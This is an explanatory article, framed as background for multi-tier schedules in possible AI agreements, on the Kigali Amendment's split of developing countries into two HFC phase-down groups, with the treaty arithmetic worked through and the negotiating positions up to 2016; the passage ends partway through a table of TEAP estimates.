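# The Kigali Amendment's two developing-country groups, and whether AI agreements should use multi-tier schedules

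## Developing countries under the Montreal Protocol before 2016

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which governments limit, and in most cases end, the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet rays. In October 2016 its parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment was also the first ozone agreement to split developing countries into two groups with different deadlines. Ten countries got the later deadlines: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states. An international AI agreement would face a comparable difficulty, since states differ widely in their computing power and in what they want to do with it.

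Before Kigali, all developing countries under the Protocol shared one timetable for each chemical.

### What the Protocol controls

Scientists first warned in the early 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then the standard refrigerants, could deplete the ozone layer. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016), governments responded first with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed them to cooperate on monitoring and research but did not require any cuts. The Montreal Protocol, in force from January 1989, added binding limits on some CFCs and on halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

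The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) caps each party's annual production and consumption of controlled chemicals, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A government can therefore calculate its consumption from factory and customs records, without measuring leaks. Amounts destroyed or used up in making other chemicals do not count as production. Gas inside a finished product does not count as an import, so a country that buys air conditioners already filled with refrigerant adds nothing to its consumption.

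The ceilings fall on fixed dates. Developed countries had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, cut it to 25 per cent of that level from 1994 and reach zero in 1996. The 1986 level is the baseline, the quantity used to calculate a country's permitted amounts. The freeze is the first year in which a country may not exceed its baseline, each later cut is a step, and together they form a schedule.

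The Protocol weights gases by the harm they do. It weights the older chemicals by how much ozone they destroy, and it measures HFCs in CO2-equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The treaty's annex counts a tonne of HFC-134a as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a tonne of HFC-125 as 3,500 and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675.

Suppose a country consumes 100 tonnes each of HFC-134a and HFC-125 a year. Its total is 143,000 plus 350,000, or 493,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. If that is its baseline, the freeze forbids it to go higher, and a 10 per cent step brings the ceiling down to 443,700. The country could meet the step by using less gas. It could also replace about 17.5 tonnes of HFC-125 with the same weight of HFC-32 and go on using 200 tonnes in all. (Real HFC baselines average several years and include a further term for older refrigerants.)

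### Article 5 and the shared grace period

Article 5 of the Protocol sets the terms for developing countries. The original wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, entitled a developing country to delay its compliance by ten years if its annual consumption of the controlled chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per head. Such a country, called an Article 5 party, could increase its consumption during the delay as long as it stayed under that limit. Its baseline would be its average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever was lower. From the start, then, the amount a developing country could use after its freeze depended on its consumption almost a decade after the treaty was signed.

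At their first meeting, the parties drew up a list of the countries that counted as "developing". The decision, available on the environmental law database Ecolex, lists China, India, Iran, Iraq, Bahrain and Kuwait alongside Antigua and Barbuda, Fiji and Grenada. Income played no part in the Article 5 test. The test's numerical limit did matter in the early years, and decision titles in the Ozone Secretariat's *Definitions and classification* show that the parties classed certain developing countries as outside Article 5. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) counts 147 Article 5 countries as of late 2025.

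The ten-year delay was a starting point. Later decisions set other intervals for other chemicals, as the main consumption dates in the Ozone Secretariat's current text of *Article 5* and the rest of the treaty show (small allowances for servicing and essential uses aside):

| Chemical | Freeze, non-Article 5 parties | Freeze, Article 5 parties | Zero, non-Article 5 parties | Zero, Article 5 parties |
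|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1989 | 1999 | 1996 | 2010 |
| Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | 1996 | 2013 | 2020 | 2030 |
| Methyl bromide, a fumigant | 1995 | 2002 | 2005 | 2015 |
| Hydrobromofluorocarbons | none | none | 1996 | 1996 |

The gap between the deadlines for developed countries and Article 5 parties ranges from zero to seventeen years. For CFCs, it widened to fourteen years at the final phase-out because developed countries moved their own deadline earlier, while the ten-year delay for Article 5 parties was still counted from the 1990 timetable. Each row has a single date for all Article 5 parties. China and Fiji, for example, had to freeze HCFCs in the same year and make the same percentage cuts afterwards. Their permitted tonnages differed because the percentages applied to each country's own baseline.

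Leaving Article 5 status is largely voluntary. The 0.3 kilogram test covers the CFCs and halons of the original treaty, which the world has since almost stopped using, so economic growth will not push a country over the limit. Some parties have asked to change status, usually to leave Article 5, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) noted that no country had previously nominated another. That year the United States proposed reclassifying China as a developed party, arguing that it had become one of the world's largest economies. China called this an attempt to politicise the Protocol. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau insisted that only a state itself may ask for a new status, and Kuwait wanted any test to include more than economic growth (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 23 October 2023*, 2023). Japan said that the Protocol's funding arrangements should take account of changes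 in economic standing. The item stayed on the agenda only in brackets, pending informal talks.

### The Multilateral Fund and the technical panel

The 1987 text gave developing countries extra time to comply and a loose promise to "facilitate" aid. The parties added funding in 1990, when they created the Multilateral Fund at a meeting in London. Developed countries pay into it according to the United Nations scale of assessments, and it covers the "agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties, meaning the extra expense of complying. For example, it can pay to refit a refrigerator factory's production line for a new gas, but not for the ordinary cost of making refrigerators. The fund also pays for closing chemical plants, running national ozone offices, and training technicians and customs officers.

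Donors and developing countries share control of the Multilateral Fund. An Executive Committee of seven Article 5 and seven non-Article 5 members approves its spending, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*.

Article 5 of the treaty also states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on funding and technology transfer. A developing country that has taken every practicable step but still cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the Protocol's secretariat. Other parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has considered the case. A grace period under the Protocol therefore includes both extra time and money from richer countries for the work that must be done before the deadline.

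The parties get technical advice from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which they set up in 1990. It reports on which substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, it does not recommend policy or judge national plans. The parties use its estimates in negotiations but can agree on different figures. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the panel estimated in 2026 that the Fund would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027–2029, but in November the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The large carryover suggests that the gap was not simply due to stinginess. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had complained a year earlier that the Fund was failing to spend its existing budget.

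### Amendments and adjustments

One of the two ways the parties can change the Protocol is by adopting an adjustment, which tightens the dates or quantities for a chemical the treaty already covers. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting. An adjustment binds every party, normally six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to approve it.

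Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The United Nations Development Programme's note *Ratification of Kigali Amendment* counts Kigali as the fifth amendment. Kigali needed 20 ratifications to enter into force, and by October 2026 it had 175 of a possible 198, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

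This distinction gave reluctant countries considerable leverage in 2016. Other parties could not impose HFC limits on India or Saudi Arabia by vote, because either could decline to ratify. Reluctant countries did face some pressure to join, since the Protocol bans trade in controlled chemicals with states that have not accepted the controls on them. That threat is most effective when nearly every other country has joined, which gave negotiators another reason to find terms that the large, hesitant consumers would accept.

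### From CFCs to HFCs

The Protocol created much of the market for HFCs. As industry phased out CFCs, it turned first to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do far less damage to ozone. HCFC-22, a common air-conditioning gas, has 5.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting effect of CFC-12 on the treaty's scale. Because HCFCs still deplete ozone, the parties put them under control too in 1992. Manufacturers moved on to HFCs, which came onto the market in the early 1990s.

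The climate benefit was less certain. Tonne for tonne, HFC-134a has about an eighth of the warming effect of CFC-12. But an equal blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125, which became a common replacement for HCFC-22 in room air conditioners, has a global warming potential of nearly 2,090 by the treaty's values, compared with 1,810 for HCFC-22.

In 2016 the use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this growth to the phase-out of CFCs and HCFCs and the steady rise in the number of cooling appliances. Both causes were present in developing countries, where the HCFC freeze had begun in 2013 and the first cut had followed in 2015, just as more households could afford air conditioning. *Primer on HFCs* (Zaelke, Borgford-Parnell and colleagues, 2016) reported that sales of room air conditioners were rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year in India, China and Brazil.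 It also put developing countries' share of global HFC emissions at nearly half, a figure inferred from the difference between atmospheric measurements and developed countries' reports.

Zaelke and colleagues, who worked for an institute campaigning for a fast phase-down, estimated that HFCs had caused only about 1 per cent of global warming to date. They argued for the phase-down because HFC use was on course to double every five to seven years, and would add as much as half a degree of warming by 2100 if this growth continued.

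HFCs already fell under the UN climate convention, so it was not obvious that an ozone treaty should control them. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, listed the legal aspects of moving them to the Montreal Protocol among the disputed issues in the 2016 talks. The legal argument for the move, according to the Ozone Secretariat, was that the Vienna Convention obliges its parties to protect health and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. This argument was somewhat indirect, since HFCs had been chosen because they do not deplete ozone. The practical argument was stronger. Substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, and the Protocol could limit what factories made and sold, whereas the climate agreements cover emissions, which in this case leak from millions of separate machines. The Protocol also had a fund and a technical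 panel with decades of experience in the same industries.

### One category in 2016

The Protocol's grouping of countries was less well suited to controlling HFCs. Its single developing-country category now included China, which the United States would later try to remove from it, and India, where a large expansion of air conditioning was still to come. It included small island states, two of which, Micronesia and Mauritius, had made the first proposal to control HFCs in 2009. It also included the rich, very hot Gulf states. The United Arab Emirates told the Kigali meeting that it had always complied without money from the Fund, though it was eligible, but that it could not find refrigerants suited to its climate on its own.

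A single set of dates would have treated developing countries very unequally. Setting the baseline a few years later makes it much larger for a country whose use is doubling every five to seven years, but makes little difference once use has levelled off. A date late enough for the countries where use was growing fastest would have given every other developing country the same extra years, harming the climate. During the Kigali talks, Down To Earth reported that the parties were close to agreeing on two baselines for developing countries instead of one, which the Protocol had never done before.

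## The four schedules and how their arithmetic works

The parties eventually agreed on two baselines for developing countries and divided the developed countries as well. The second split was also new to the Protocol, according to the Ozone Secretariat's tenth-anniversary briefing, *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The table below sets out the four schedules from the treaty text, as published by the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). The limits are percentages of each country's own baseline.

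| | Non-Article 5, main group | Non-Article 5, five countries | Article 5, Group 1 | Article 5, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| HCFC component (share of HCFC baseline) | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| Opening limit | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 100% from 2024 (freeze) | 100% from 2028 (freeze) |
| Later limits | 60% from 2024 | 65% from 2025 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
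| | 30% from 2029 | 30% from 2029 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
| | 20% from 2034 | 20% from 2034 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Group 2 consists of Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All other Article 5 parties are in Group 1. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2018) puts their number at 137. Group 1 includes China, the largest producer of HFCs according to *Highlights Kigali Amendment* (2016), a note from the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development. The five non-Article 5 countries with their own schedule are Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

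The Protocol phases out CFCs and HCFCs but only phases down HFCs. Under all four schedules, countries may keep using 15 or 20 per cent of their baseline indefinitely. Developed countries have no freeze because their first limit is already a cut.

The split among non-Article 5 parties is minor. The five countries start a year later, and from 2020 to 2028 their ceiling is five percentage points higher than the main group's, except in 2024, when it is 95 per cent and the main group's is 60. The difference over those years totals three-quarters of one year's baseline, and from 2029 the percentages are identical. A larger HCFC component also raises the five countries' baselines somewhat. The two Article 5 schedules, by contrast, differ until 2047.

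A country that makes HFCs also has a production ceiling, which it calculates the same way from its own production figures. Exports reduce its consumption but not its production, so selling abroad does not help it meet the production ceiling.

### How the treaty assigns countries to groups

*Decision XXVIII/2*, which the parties adopted at the same meeting as the amendment, lists the ten countries and labels them "Article 5, group 2, parties". The amendment itself does not name them. It adds a paragraph to Article 5 that gives every Article 5 party the Group 1 baseline and schedule. The paragraph then sets out the later baseline years and dates, and provides that "the Parties may decide" to let a party use those instead. The split among non-Article 5 parties has the same legal form, since the treaty contains both options and the decision names the five countries.

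Under this wording, the parties could move a country from one group to the other by another decision, without an amendment that each state would have to ratify. They do not appear to have used this power. The Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali mentions no change to the groups or the schedules.

Neither document contains a test for group membership, such as a threshold for income, temperature or HFC use. The parties chose the ten Group 2 countries, which have later dates, through a mixture of climate, expected growth and bargaining. A country in either group therefore keeps its dates even if it becomes richer or grows faster.

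The treaty sets the dates and percentages, and both Article 5 schedules are "subject to any adjustments". The parties could therefore tighten the Group 2 schedule by adjustment, even if India or Saudi Arabia voted against it. A country that has ratified the amendment has less protection against a tighter schedule than it had in 2016 against the amendment as a whole. The percentages in the Ozone Secretariat's current text of Article 5 are still the ones agreed in Kigali.

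*Decision XXVIII/2* gives Group 2 two further advantages, one of them financial. In Group 1 countries, the Multilateral Fund will not pay to convert factory capacity installed after 1 January 2020. For Group 2 the cut-off is 1 January 2024, so capacity installed over four more years qualifies for support.

The other is a possible compliance deferral, which would postpone any judgement on whether a country has met its limit. The decision asked TEAP, the Protocol's technical panel, to review the available technology four or five years before 2028. The parties could then consider deferring compliance with the Group 2 freeze by two years if growth in the relevant industries passed "a certain threshold", which the decision left undefined. TEAP delivered a technical review in 2024, and the parties asked it to include an update on substitutes suitable for Group 2 in its 2026 assessment.

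Hot countries in either group can also use a heat exemption, which removes three types of air-conditioning equipment from the limits for an initial four years from the freeze. Eligibility depends on a temperature test and a separate list of countries.

The amendment's other duties are the same for both groups. All Article 5 parties had until 2021 to start licensing HFC imports and exports. Since 2020, any party that has ratified and makes HCFCs or HFCs has had to destroy, as far as practicable, the HFC-23 its plants generate as a by-product. HFC-23 is the most potent gas on the list, with 14,800 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Group 2 countries get no extra time to deal with it, although they have no ceiling on their HFC use until 2028. From 2033, all parties must stop trading HFCs with states outside the amendment.

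### The baseline formula

For an Article 5 party, the baseline for consumption is:

**baseline = average annual HFC consumption over the three baseline years + 0.65 × HCFC baseline**

The HCFC baseline is the country's average HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010, which also determines its HCFC limits. Both terms are in CO2-equivalent. A country that consumed 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year in 2009 and 2010 has an HCFC baseline of 1.81 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and 65 per cent of that adds about 1.18 million tonnes to its HFC baseline.

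*The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a fact sheet from the UN Environment Programme's OzonAction branch, explains that the HFC baseline includes HCFCs, an older group of refrigerants, because Article 5 countries were still phasing them out under plans the Fund had already approved and would replace some of them with HFCs. A baseline that counted only HFCs would have penalised countries that had not yet made the switch. Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that in Kigali the European Union gave a similar reason to countries that wanted a later freeze, telling them that 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline was included to help them comply.

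The 65 per cent figure also matches the HCFC limit for 2020 to 2024, when Article 5 parties could consume at most 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline. A Group 1 country that used its full allowance in 2020–2022 therefore received credit for about the amount it still had to replace. The Group 2 formula also uses 65 per cent, but the HCFC limit fell to 32.5 per cent in 2025, in the middle of that group's baseline years. If a Group 2 country replaced those HCFCs with HFCs, the HFCs count in its HFC average while the HCFCs they replaced still count in the HCFC component, which makes the formula a little more generous than it looks.

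### One country under both sets of rules

Directly comparing the final targets, a cut of 80 per cent for Group 1 and 85 per cent for Group 2, is misleading because the percentages apply to different baselines and take effect in different years. The parties negotiated the baselines, freeze dates and schedules as a package.

Suppose a country's HFC consumption is 100 units in 2020 and grows by 10 per cent a year, the lower end of the range for global growth in 2016. A unit could be a million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The country's HCFC baseline is 50 units, so its HCFC component is 32.5 units in either group.

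Under the Group 1 rules, the country averages its use in 2020, 2021 and 2022, which is 100, 110 and 121 units. The average is 110.3 and the baseline is 142.8. Under the Group 2 rules, it averages 146.4, 161.1 and 177.2 units for 2024, 2025 and 2026. That gives 161.5, and a baseline of 194.0. Its ceilings would then be:

| Years | Annual ceiling in Group 1 | Annual ceiling in Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
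| 2024–2027 | 142.8 | none |
| 2028 | 142.8 | 194.0 |
| 2029–2031 | 128.6 | 194.0 |
| 2032–2034 | 128.6 | 174.6 |
| 2035–2036 | 100.0 | 174.6 |
| 2037–2039 | 100.0 | 155.2 |
| 2040–2041 | 71.4 | 155.2 |
| 2042–2044 | 71.4 | 135.8 |
| 2045–2046 | 28.6 | 135.8 |
| 2047 onwards | 28.6 | 29.1 |

HFCs warm the climate for years after they leak, so the total amount a schedule allows matters more than its limit in any single year. Both developing-country schedules are in force from 2028. From then through 2050, a Group 1 country is limited to 100 per cent of its baseline for one year, 90 per cent for six years, 70 per cent for five, 50 per cent for five and 20 per cent for six, which adds up to 13.6 times its baseline. A Group 2 country is limited to 100 per cent for four years, then 90, 80 and 70 per cent for five years each, and 15 per cent for the last four, which adds up to 16.6 times its baseline.

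Multiplying by the unrounded baselines gives the country a ceiling of about 1,942 units over the 23 years in Group 1 and about 3,221 in Group 2. The country could therefore use 66 per cent more HFCs in Group 2, though it may well stay below the ceiling in either group.

### Where the extra allowance comes from

The later baseline accounts for more of the difference than the slower steps do. The Group 2 baseline is 1.36 times the Group 1 baseline, because the country has had four more years to grow. With the Group 2 baseline and the Group 1 steps, the country's total would be 2,639 units. The slower Group 2 steps multiply the total by 1.22, which is 16.6 divided by 13.6. With those steps and the Group 1 baseline, the total would be 2,371 units. Together, the two factors make the Group 2 total 1.66 times the Group 1 total.

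In this example, the baseline years matter more to the country than the dates of the freeze and the final cut, and the country can still influence the result by how much it consumes in those years. Publicity about the amendment tends to focus on the two dates.

The benefit of Group 2's slower steps is concentrated near the end. Its schedule allows three more baseline-years than Group 1's between 2028 and 2050, and one of the three comes from 2045 and 2046, when Group 1 is at 20 per cent of its baseline and Group 2 is at 70. From 2032 to 2034, both groups are at 90 per cent, so their limits differ only because their baselines do.

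From 2047 the gap almost disappears. Group 1 is allowed 20 per cent of its smaller baseline, or 28.6 units, and Group 2 is allowed 15 per cent of its larger one, or 29.1 units, so Group 2's deeper final cut roughly cancels out its higher starting point. The concession to Group 2 therefore lies mostly in the years before 2047. Extending the count from 2050 to 2060 only raises the gap between the two groups' totals from about 1,279 units to 1,284.

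Such a path ends in a steep drop in 2047, when the country's ceiling in Group 2 falls from 135.8 to 29.1 units, a cut of 79 per cent in one year. The sharpest drop in Group 1, in 2045, is 60 per cent. Air conditioners sold in the early 2040s will still need refrigerant for repairs after 2047, so a Group 2 government that means to comply would have to cut well before the schedule forces it to. If it waits, it will have a strong reason to ask for more time.

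The count from 2028 also leaves out 2024–2027, when only Group 1 has a ceiling. Over those four years the country could use at most 571 units in Group 1. In Group 2 it would use 679 if growth continued at 10 per cent, and the amendment would allow more. Including those years widens the gap to about 1,387 units, though in percentage terms it shrinks from 66 to 55 per cent.

Group 2 has the harder task in one respect, because its freeze would require a larger cut from the growth trend. At 10 per cent growth, the country's use would reach 146.4 units in 2024, so meeting the Group 1 ceiling of 142.8 would require a 2 per cent cut. By 2028 its use would reach 214.4, and meeting the Group 2 ceiling of 194.0 would require a 9 per cent cut. The cuts differ because the HCFC component is 32.5 units in both cases, which adds 29 per cent to the HFC average for 2020–2022 but only 20 per cent to the larger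 average for 2024–2026.

If the country took the two-year compliance deferral and its use kept growing at 10 per cent through 2028 and 2029, it would exceed its ceilings by about 62 units in total, or 2 per cent of what the Group 2 schedule permits up to 2050. The deferral would matter a good deal to a government facing a breach in 2028, but its direct effect on the climate would be small compared with that of the baseline and the steps, provided the country then came back under its ceiling.

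### Faster growth

The difference between the groups depends heavily on the growth rate. At 15 per cent a year, the upper end of the 2016 range, the Group 1 baseline rises only a little, from 142.8 to 148.3 units, because its three baseline years come soon after the starting point. The Group 2 baseline rises from 194.0 to 234.9. Group 2's permitted use over 2028–2050 is then 3,900 units, 93 per cent more than Group 1's 2,016. The slower steps contribute a factor of 1.22 at any growth rate, and the later baseline now contributes 1.58.

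The final levels also diverge, to 29.7 and 35.2 units. They are equal only when the Group 2 baseline is exactly a third larger than the Group 1 baseline would have been, because the final limit is 20 per cent of baseline in Group 1 and 15 per cent in Group 2. Growth of 10 per cent comes close to producing that difference. A country growing more slowly would have a lower permanent limit in Group 2 than in Group 1. If its HFC use did not grow at all, the two baselines would be identical and its only gain from Group 2 would be the slower steps.

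Group 2's actual baselines will not be complete until after 2026, the last baseline year. Under the Ozone Secretariat's reporting rules, governments have nine months from the end of a baseline year to report their data, so the ten countries' 2026 data are due by the end of September 2027, three months before their freeze begins.

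## Rival proposals up to July 2016

The amendment's two developing-country schedules resulted from seven years of argument, mostly over whether the Montreal Protocol should cover HFCs at all. Governments did not bargain in detail over baseline years and freeze dates until July 2016, three months before the Kigali meeting.

### The dispute over where HFCs belonged

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed the first HFC amendment in 2009, and Morocco joined them, according to IGSD's *Nearly 200 Countries Adopt Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol* (2016). Delegates discussed the proposal in Geneva in July 2009 and argued over whether HFCs belonged under the Montreal Protocol or the UN climate convention. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) noted at the time that the amendment could give developing countries their first target for reducing emissions of a greenhouse gas that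 does not harm the ozone layer.

That prospect helps explain the resistance. India wanted to deal with HFCs under the climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol, where the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" put more of the burden on developed countries. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time and money, but it did eventually bind them.

The United States, Canada and Mexico brought a second proposal to the parties' meeting in Port Ghalib, Egypt, that November. Inside Climate News' *Failure of 'Super Greenhouse Gas' Deal Raises Stakes in Copenhagen* (2009) reported that the European Union did not object to using the Protocol but did not want to disturb the Copenhagen climate talks, which were a month away.

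Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–8 November 2009* (2009) recorded other governments' practical objections. Kuwait complained that the parties were straying outside the Protocol's scope before they had finished phasing out HCFCs. Saudi Arabia was uneasy about restricting gases that had recently been considered replacements for ozone-depleting ones. Malaysia said many uses had no alternative yet, and Iraq asked for more work on alternatives for hot countries. China, India and several Arab states would not discuss HFCs under the Protocol at all, and the North American proposal was dropped, according to IISD.

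The sponsors resubmitted their proposals every year, and opponents used procedure to delay them. The parties can only reach an official decision on an issue after discussing it in a formal contact group. IISD reported that India, China, Argentina and some others prevented one from forming at Bali in 2011. At Bangkok in 2013, India objected to having the amendments on the agenda, with support from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Down To Earth's *Montreal Protocol: India opposes discussion on HFCs on opening day* pointed out that the G20 governments, including India's, had recently issued a joint statement on addressing HFCs under the Protocol.

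But the opposition was beginning to divide. Radhakrishnan's *Montreal Protocol Meeting (MOP 25)* reports that South Africa, which usually sided with Brazil, India and China in such talks, called for a contact group in Bangkok. A year later, in Paris, the parties agreed to hold a workshop and an extra negotiating session on HFCs in 2015.

### India's proposal and the Dubai Pathway

India submitted its own amendment proposal in April 2015. Article 5 parties would use their average consumption in 2028–2030 as the baseline, freeze consumption in 2031 and cut it to 15 per cent of the baseline by 2050. Carbon Pulse's *India in HFC talks U-turn but "asking for a lot", say experts* (2015) described the reversal as part of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's effort to shed India's reputation for obstructing climate talks.

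India argued that developing countries needed the delay so that safe, proven and affordable alternatives would be on sale before their industries had to switch. It also wanted the Multilateral Fund to pay "full conversion costs" instead of the usual incremental ones. India defined these to include patents, research and the profits lost when a plant closed, according to UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016).

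Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency told Carbon Pulse that the plan would encourage HFC industries to expand and then expect other countries to pay for converting them. The baseline years support the first part of this criticism. In the earlier example, where a country's HFC use grows by 10 per cent a year, its use would average about 236 units in 2028–2030, compared with 161 in the Group 2 baseline years. Every extra tonne that a country used in the late 2020s would have raised its ceiling for the next two decades.

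India's allies did not follow its move. A statement from the April 2015 session in Bangkok, reposted on a blog as *African group spurs progress towards…* (2015), described strong opposition from Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states. The African Group, which represents 54 countries, did support an amendment that year.

The parties compromised on procedure in Dubai in November 2015. UNEP's *Decision XXVII/1*, known as the Dubai Pathway, committed them "to work within the Montreal Protocol to an HFC amendment in 2016". This gave supporters of an amendment the forum they wanted and a target date. In return, the parties would first work through a list of "challenges" raised by the reluctant countries, such as funding, the lack of alternatives for hot climates and the overlap with the HCFC phase-out. The Pathway also provided for extra meetings in 2016. At the first, in Geneva in April,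 the parties agreed in principle on an exemption for hot climates.

### What governments wanted in Vienna

The next round took place in Vienna from 15 to 23 July 2016. The parties first discussed funding, and early on 17 July they agreed on most of the principles for what the Fund would cover, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–23 July 2016* (2016). They then turned to baselines and dates, which were harder to agree on.

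The African Group, the Pacific islands and much of Latin America wanted to start early. Mexico argued that an early baseline would bring earlier control over HFCs and earlier access to funding. It added that a long delay would leave developing countries further behind as developed ones moved to newer technology. Switzerland warned developing-country manufacturers that if their schedule ran far behind that of developed countries, they would have to give up sales there or convert without financial support. The United States also linked early funding to an early start. Its secretary of state, John Kerry, said that countries providing about three-quarters of the Fund's money had promised additional money to help developing countries carry out an amendment.

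China was willing to accept controls, but it wanted to follow developed countries by 10 to 12 years, make a first cut of no more than 10 per cent, and be allowed to keep more than 15 per cent of the baseline at the end. It also wanted the baseline to include all of a country's HCFC and HFC consumption, which it called equitable and easy to understand.

The Gulf states' main concern was technology. Kuwait said that alternatives were not available and preferred a longer schedule like India's. Saudi Arabia wanted to avoid "double conversion", in which a factory switches from HCFCs to HFCs to meet one deadline, then must switch again to meet another. This worry was widespread. Some parties replied that many sectors already had alternatives to HFCs and that the Fund was encouraging factories to switch directly to them.

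India raised the issue of cost as well as growth, observing that the Fund had spent much less in its whole history than an HFC phase-down was expected to cost. Pakistan wanted the phase-down to pause at 50 per cent of the baseline until the parties had reviewed the available technology. Iran asked for each five-year reduction step to be decided five years in advance.

Many governments also did not know how much HFC they used. Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia mentioned the lack of reliable data, and some had no accounting system for HFCs. A later baseline would give them time to start measuring their use. The United States replied that the Protocol had used historical data before, and Armenia and Australia recalled that most countries had lacked such systems when the parties set the CFC baselines.

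### Six positions

The European Union, the United States and other developed countries tried to break the deadlock with a joint proposal that included only 25 per cent of HCFC consumption in the baseline. For the country in the earlier example, that would have added 12.5 units instead of the 32.5 in the final formula. The sponsors said they had meant to raise the Article 5 baseline, and it was higher than in the North American proposal. One Article 5 party pointed out that, compared with the island states' proposal, the Article 5 baseline was lower and the developed-country baseline was higher. Down To Earth's *Montreal Protocol: what came from Vienna negotiations?* reported that India, China and Middle Eastern countries rejected the plan because it put most of the burden on developing countries.

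The negotiators left Vienna with a chart of six positions on the Article 5 dates, which UNEP's *Party proposals regarding baselines, freeze dates and first reduction steps* reproduces. The last column below gives the HFC use that each position would avoid if all Article 5 parties froze on its freeze date and made no further cuts. The figures come from TEAP's calculations in UNEP's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting* (2016).

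| Proponents | HFC baseline years | Freeze | HFC use avoided to 2050, in gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Group, Pacific islands, 14 Latin American and Caribbean countries, EU and other developed countries | 2017–2019 | 2021 | 63.2 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina, English-speaking Caribbean, Cuba | 2021–2023 | 2025 | 50.9 |
| China, Pakistan | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 | 50.4 |
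| Six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 2028 | 41.5 |
| Iran | 2024–2027 | 2029 | 39.7 |
| India | 2028–2030 | 2031 | 29.7 |

China and Pakistan gave a range of years because they had not chosen specific ones. The parties had agreed that every baseline would average three consecutive years and include an HCFC component, but they had not agreed on the size of that component.

The earliest dates had the most support. One delegate counted 121 parties behind the 2017–2019 baseline, but these included the EU countries and other developed states, which would not be bound by it. The largest HFC producers in the developing world backed other proposals in the table.

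Countries' positions did not match the groups they later joined. The future Group 2 countries were spread over four of the six rows. Pakistan took the same position as China, a freeze two or three years earlier than the one it later received in Group 2. The Gulf states had proposed the baseline years and freeze date that Group 2 would receive.

Each proposal covered all Article 5 parties, so a late date would have been much more harmful to the climate than the proposing country's own use would suggest. The Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), an Indian research institute, cited projections that China would produce 31 per cent of global HFC emissions in 2050 and India 7 per cent. India's proposal would have set China's freeze at 2031 too, about five years later than China itself was asking for.

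A few delegates suggested treating developing countries differently from one another. Iran, with Cuba, called for the parties to consider national circumstances, and proposed baselines that varied with them. Saudi Arabia preferred baselines designed for particular situations rather than particular countries. By the end of the week, the co-chair of the talks reported two new options. The parties could offer a choice of two baseline periods, or each country could pick three years from a range. Neither option came with a list of which countries would use which dates.

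### TEAP's comparison of the four amendment proposals

Only four proposals were formal amendments with reduction targets as well as baselines: the North American, Indian, EU and island states' texts. In Vienna the parties asked TEAP to estimate their climate benefits and their cost to the Multilateral Fund, and UNEP circulated the results in September. These are the figures for Article 5 parties:

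| Proposal | Freeze | Baseline (million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year) | Final limit | HFC use avoided to 2050 (gigatonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Cost to the Fund ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American | 2021 | 836 | 15% | 75.9 | 3.4–5.3 |
| Island states | 2020 | 1,278 | 10% | 75.0 | 4.6–7.0 |
| EU | 2019 | 1,372 | 15% | 53.3 | 5.6–8.5 |
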